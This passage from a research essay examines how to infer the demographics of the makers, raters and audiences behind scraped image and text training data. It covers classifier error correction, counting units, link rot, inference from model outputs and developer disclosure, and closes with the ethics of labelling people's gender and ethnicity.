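Even if resampling removed the difference in numbers, the models might still draw women differently, just as the nurses in the earlier example stayed unbalanced despite equal numbers of men and women. If generators change the way CLIP does, the share of women would shift early in fine-tuning and the associations more slowly, so a short experiment could miss a real effect on how women look or what they do. The team should therefore save copies of each model at several points during fine-tuning.

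Separating the audience's influence from the makers' would take four sets: boys' comics by men, boys' comics by women, girls' comics by men and girls' comics by women. Girls' comics by men would probably be the hardest set to fill, because men drew much of the early material. To match the sets by decade, the team might have to use older comics throughout, so the results might not apply to what the magazines publish now.

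Manga109 could supply the data for a pilot study once someone has traced its volumes to their original magazines. A full study would need permission to use many more series. Training adapters takes relatively few pictures, so the computing should cost much less than in the pretraining experiments with text.

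## What scraped data can show about its makers and audience

The proposed experiment with boys' and girls' comics is possible because somebody recorded who drew each series and which magazine ran it. Scraped data rarely come with such records. The table compares the nine cases by what researchers know about each group of people and about the models' outputs.

| Case | Makers | Audience | Selectors | Depicted people | Outputs |
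|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese comics | Named, gender not counted | Publisher's surveys | Manga109's choices documented | Not counted | Not tested |
| Danbooru | Unknown | Guessed | Votes counted, voters unknown | Counted from tags | A few examples |
| CivitAI | Unknown | Requests counted, gender unknown | Downloads counted | Same as outputs | Posted pictures classified |
| LAION-400M | Only websites known | Unknown | Filter known | Classified automatically | Compared with the data |
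| Aesthetics predictor | Only websites known | Unknown | Raters counted, gender mostly unknown | Caption words counted | Scores compared |
| BookCorpus | Number estimated | Guessed from genre | Rule known | Not counted | Models with and without novels compared |
| Talking animals | Gender known in one study | Small children intended | Goodreads users, for one sample | Counted by hand | Stories counted |
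| Web pages | Owners' own descriptions | Unknown | Filters rebuilt | Only mentions counted | American and British English compared |
| Changed mixtures | Forum group known in one study | Not varied | Raters' gender known in one study | Balance set by researchers | Compared between models |

Researchers know most about depicted people and outputs because anyone with the files can count them. Only the comics come with figures for their readers' age and gender. Data on one category can't replace missing data on another. For instance, many pictures of women don't prove that the voters were men.

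### From groups to individuals

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for the groups they belong to. In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson gave an example from the American census. States with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy rates, yet foreign-born people were more likely to be illiterate than native-born people. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where more of the native-born population could read.

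Political scientists face the same problem when they know how a district voted but not how its White, Black and Hispanic residents each voted. According to *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026), some refuse to draw any conclusions from such totals. Others use surveys, although the people who answer may not be typical.

The same thing could happen with two image archives. These numbers are invented and assume that everyone uploads equally often:

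| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaders who are men | 80% | 40% |
| Men's uploads that show women | 68% | 44% |
| Women's uploads that show women | 78% | 54% |
| All uploads that show women | 70% | 50% |

On both sites, women upload pictures of women more often than men do. An analyst who had only the first and last rows would probably conclude the opposite. The sites must differ for some reason other than their users' gender, such as the series those users follow.

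Readership figures also show very little about a small group of readers. In 2013, 79.8% of *Jump*'s readers were male. If 5% of the readers drew fan art, the artists could all have been male or all female, since there were enough readers of either sex to make up that 5%. Even if half the readers drew fan art, anywhere from about 60% to 100% of the artists could have been male.

Knowing a rater's demographic group may add little to predictions of their ratings once a researcher has other ratings from that person. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a program to predict how 5,002 Americans would rate online comments for toxicity. One version learned only from each person's other ratings. A second also had a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. A third was like the second, but with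 people shuffled between the groups at random. The three versions scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 out of 100 for women, and 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 for men. None of the differences between versions was statistically significant.

Group membership could still help when a researcher has no earlier ratings to use, but Orlikowski and colleagues did not test this. They also tested only one attribute at a time, so they could have missed an effect specific to, say, young men without a degree.

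### Errors in automatic labels

A classifier misses some members of a group and wrongly includes some people outside it. Sensitivity is the fraction of members it finds, and specificity is the fraction of non-members it correctly leaves out. If p is the group's true share, the share that the classifier reports is:

observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a group makes up 1% of the people in a dataset, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The observed share is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.03, or about 3.9%, nearly four times the true share. Among 10,000 people, the counts would be:

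| | In the group | Not in the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Number the classifier puts in the group | 90 | 297 | 387 |

Only 23% of the people with the label belong to the group. A researcher who used these labels to study the group's jobs or clothes would mostly be describing other people. The same classifier would cause little error for a common group, giving an estimate of 42% when the true share is 45%.

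Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true share. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents, gives the standard version, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For rare groups, the result depends heavily on the exact specificity. With an observed share of 3.87% and a sensitivity of 90%, the estimates are:

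| Assumed specificity | Estimated true share |
|---|---|
| 97.5% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 1.0% |
| 96.5% | 0.4% |
| 96% | below zero |

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the corrected estimate is negative whenever the observed share is lower than the false-positive rate. Measuring specificity to within half a percentage point would require hand-checking about 4,500 people from outside the group. Girrbach and colleagues had people check 648 images from LAION-400M across all their categories. For even rarer groups, the correction can fail completely. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for pregnancies in police crash reports, warns that at a share of about one in a thousand, false positives outnumber true cases unless specificity is nearly perfect.

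The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same for every item, a limitation that *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges in its own use of the formula. Suppose the classifier's specificity is 97% for photographs but 90% for drawings. If the group's true share is 1% in both, the classifier will report 3.9% for photographs and 10.8% for drawings, so the group will seem almost three times as common in drawings.

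Error rates can also vary with age and ethnicity. If a classifier often mistakes older women for younger ones, as may have happened with the CivitAI pictures, a dataset will seem to lack older women even if it contains many. Girrbach and colleagues' race classifier labelled about 28% of the boxes in LAION-400M as White, four times as many as the next largest group. If it mislabelled only 2% of White people as Middle Eastern, it would wrongly add about 0.6% of all the boxes to a much smaller group. The classifier was right on 87.4% of its test images, but the test had equal numbers from each category, so the labels for rare groups are probably less reliable in the full dataset.

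Comparing two sets of images with the same classifier cancels some of its errors, but only if the classifier makes those errors equally often in both sets. Seshadri and colleagues kept only faces whose gender CLIP could identify with at least 90% confidence. If generated faces look more conventionally male or female than photographed ones, this rule would remove a larger share of the photographs, and the people in those photographs might not be typical.

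### What to count

The unit of counting can reverse a result. Suppose a collection has 60 portraits of one woman each and 20 team photographs of ten men each:

| Unit | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Images | 60 of 80, or 75% |
| People | 60 of 260, or 23% |
| Images used in training, if each team photograph appears four times | 60 of 140, or 43% |
| Images used in training, without duplicates but with each portrait used twice | 120 of 140, or 86% |

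LAION-400M has a milder version of this problem. Some of its images show dozens of people, and the gap between men and women is smaller when counting images that show only one gender than when counting individual people. Counting people is a good way to describe who appears in the dataset, but counting images may be more relevant to what a model learns, because the model trains on one caption for the whole picture.

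Text can be counted by works, by words, or by how often a model trains on it. A long fantasy series by one author may count as ten books or as a million words. Some books appear several times in BookCorpus, so a model trained on every file trained on those books more often than the rest. Developers also repeat sources deliberately. A source that supplies 2% of the text makes up almost 5% of the training if the model trains on it two and a half times and on everything else once.

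Items by the same person are not independent evidence either. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues, 2026) uses "ecological fallacy" for a different error, in which a language model processes one author's texts as if different people had written them. Counting each of CivitAI's celebrity models as a different person's choice would be the same error.

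The same ratio can come from very different amounts of data. When Taylor and colleagues measured which words were over-represented in captions of images with high aesthetic scores, "white" and "Latino" had the same PMI, −0.95. The figure for "white" came from 9,617 high-scoring images and the figure for "Latino" from only 26.

### Language, addresses, names and dead links

When nobody has recorded where makers or raters come from, researchers look for indirect evidence. Taylor and colleagues noted that the contest site was in English and that most people online at the time lived in Western countries, and inferred that the photographers who rated contest pictures were mostly Western. The locations that Buschek and Thorp found for the site's most active reviewers support this. But English alone would be weak evidence, because people in India and Nigeria also write it. A web address is also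 weak evidence, because a shop in Jakarta can use a ".com" address and a server in Virginia.

First names are also an unreliable way to infer a maker's gender. "Andrea" is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States, and some makers use pen names. Hiromu Arakawa, who drew *Fullmetal Alchemist*, is a woman with a masculine pen name, so an analyst relying on first names would count her as a man. This error would be most common in boys' comics if women there had more reason to use masculine pen names.

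Writing style can reveal more if a researcher has several texts by the same person. Soni and colleagues trained a language model to estimate bloggers' ages from their posts, and its estimates correlated at 0.86 with the recorded ages. It was much worse at choosing a blogger's occupation from five options, scoring 55 out of 100. The bloggers typically had nine posts each, but for most scraped pages, nobody knows which other pages the same person wrote.

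Dead links can change a dataset after its release. *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets* (2023) examined 24 datasets with more than 270 million links and found that over 20% of the content was gone. Older links are more likely to be dead. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) describes a study of 27.3 million addresses archived since 1996, about 65% of which no longer worked in 2023.

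Images that can no longer be downloaded may differ from the rest. *LAION-5B* advises people who want their pictures out of the dataset to have the host website delete them, so images of people who object are more likely to disappear. Girrbach and colleagues could not download 9.3% of LAION-400M, and women made up 35% of the people in the images they did get. If the missing images had as many people on average as the others, women's share of the original dataset could have been anywhere from 32% to 41%. The extremes would require the missing people to be all men or all women, which is very unlikely. With 65% of the images missing, the range would be 12% to 77%.

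### From outputs back to data

When a model's training data are secret, researchers sometimes try to infer them from its output. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) tested ten popular versions of Stable Diffusion with prompts for nude men and nude women. Genitals were out of frame or covered in 54% of the pictures of men and 18% of the pictures of women. The models also gave 12% of the men female genitals, but never gave women male ones. The researchers concluded that the training data probably contained more female than male nudity.

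That may be true, but they considered only one alternative, that transgender people were over-represented in the data, and thought it unlikely. There are several others:

- **Cropping.** The training data could have as many nude men as nude women, but with more of the men cropped at the waist.
- **Captions.** If captions mention nudity more often for women, the models may connect the word "nude" with female bodies even if the pictures are balanced. Uneven captions had a similar effect in Seshadri and colleagues' study of occupations.
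- **Later training.** Five of the ten models came from CivitAI, including the two with the clearest errors. Their creators' additional training could have caused the problem without any imbalance in Stable Diffusion's original data.
- **Difficulty.** Image generators have often drawn hands badly even though photographs of people are full of hands. An error can mean that something is hard to draw, rather than rare in the data.
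- **Filtering.** A safety filter may have removed explicit pictures of men and women at different rates, so the balance after filtering could differ from the balance in the scraped data.
- **Measurement.** An automatic moderation service labelled the generated pictures, and it may have misread malformed anatomy.

An output is good evidence for one explanation only if it would be much less likely under the others. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the data have more female nudity. If these errors would occur 80% of the time with such data and 60% of the time without them, seeing the errors should raise that estimate only to 57%. Researchers could study LAION's records directly for early versions of Stable Diffusion. Retraining on a different mixture of data would be a stronger test of the cause.

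In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) make a more careful attempt to work backwards from text. They have a language model write from neutral prompts, then use a classifier to sort the text into domains such as books, code and Wikipedia. Because they know how often the classifier confuses each pair of domains, they can correct each domain's share, much as the formula above does for a single group.

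They tested the method on eight models with published training mixtures by measuring the overlap between estimated and true shares (100% minus half the sum of the absolute differences). The overlap was 79–95% with six broad domains, 62–66% with 17 domains and 30% with 87 programming languages. The results for broad domains are less impressive than they look because web pages dominate the mixtures. For Llama 1, Meta's first Llama model, web pages made up 82% of the training mixture. Guessing 70% for web pages and dividing the rest equally among the other five domains would give an overlap of 88%, compared with about 95% for the method.

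The method also needs a complete list of the domains and a classifier that can tell them apart. Estimating the share of text by women would require a classifier that recognises women's writing, but the program that guessed Wattpad authors' gender from stereotypes was right only 53% of the time. At that accuracy, the denominator in the correction would be only about 0.06, so a one-point error in the observed share would become an error of about 17 points in the estimate. A program that used more than stereotypes might do better.

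Tokenizers are another source of evidence. Developers usually build one by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters or fragments, so the order of the joins reflects how common each pair was in the data. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to estimate that 99% of the data for GPT-2's tokenizer was English, and that books made up 7–26% of the data for each tokenizer it studied. But developers don't always train the model on the same mixture of data as the tokenizer.

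Researchers can also test whether particular works were in a model's training data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests for single documents and whole collections, and its examples include copyrighted books and scientific papers. A novelist could use such a test to look for her own books, but not to find out who wrote the rest of the training data.

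### What developers disclose

Islam and Zaman scored 41 language model releases in their October 2026 study of pretraining documentation, using 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI companies' openness. In 27 of the releases, the developer had published the model's weights but little of the material behind it. In the other 14, the developer had also published training code and the data, or directions for obtaining them. The first group averaged 5.2 out of 24 and the second averaged 16.1.

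| What the developer disclosed | Weights only (27) | Weights, code and data (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 23 | 14 |
| How the developer processed the data | 10 | 14 |
| Largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
| Share of each domain | 0 | 3 |
| Share of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Enough detail to reassemble the data | 0 | 14 |

Newer releases are not always better documented. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same model family, the documentation score fell 11 times and rose six times. For Llama 1, Meta named seven sources and gave the share of each, including 4.5% for books and 4.5% for Wikipedia. For Llama 3.1, it gave shares only for broad categories, such as 50% for general knowledge and 25% for mathematics and reasoning. The general knowledge category could include fiction, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much.

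The criteria are strict, so outsiders may still be able to learn something where the result is zero. None of the 14 more open releases met the requirement for language shares, but a researcher could download the data and calculate them. This is much harder when a developer publishes only the weights. The study excluded models whose weights are secret, and it did not cover post-training.

For most of the 27 weights-only releases, outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the training text was romance, fan fiction or children's stories, how often the model saw each source, or which websites lost most of their pages to filters. They may be able to show that a particular book was included, but not that a whole kind of book was rare. None of the 24 criteria covers the age or gender of the people who wrote the data, so a release could get a perfect score without disclosing either.

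### The ethics of labelling people

Counting the men and women in scraped photographs requires assigning a gender to people who never agreed to it. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) calls gender classification from appearance "scientifically flawed" and warns of a high risk of systematic abuse. Yet the same work used automatic estimates of age and gender to examine ImageNet, and found that the categories with the most sexual content mainly showed young women. That pattern would have been much harder to demonstrate without such estimates.

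Girrbach and colleagues describe several harms in their own method. It can misgender people, and it leaves out non-binary people, whom neither models nor human labellers reliably recognise from pictures. Its racial categories mix skin colour, geography and ethnicity, and later researchers may treat the categories as facts. Police or advertisers could use similar classifiers to track or profile people.

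Their main argument for using these labels is that models already respond to appearance. If a model connects people who look Middle Eastern with crime, a researcher needs labels for perceived ethnicity to find out whether the training data have the same pattern. For that purpose, the label has to match what viewers perceive, even if the person identifies differently. The researchers released the boxes publicly but share the gender and ethnicity labels only on request, with conditions on their use. This reduces the risk of misuse but makes their results harder to check.

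That argument justifies some labelling, but not necessarily labels for 200 million boxes. A random sample of 10,000 people would give the shares of men and women to within about one percentage point, apart from classifier errors. Girrbach and colleagues needed more because they compared thousands of words, but 100 usable images for each of the 2,261 words in their larger list would total only about 226,000. But labelling everything lets other researchers study rare combinations that nobody thought of in advance. Whether that benefit is worth the added risk depends partly on how well the restrictions on access work.

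It is better to ask people about themselves where possible. Orlikowski and colleagues used raters who had reported their own age and gender in a survey, and the operators of a voting site could offer volunteers a similar survey, but nobody can survey everyone in a web scrape. Recording the perceived gender of Manga109's named characters would raise few of these objections, because comic characters have no privacy to protect.
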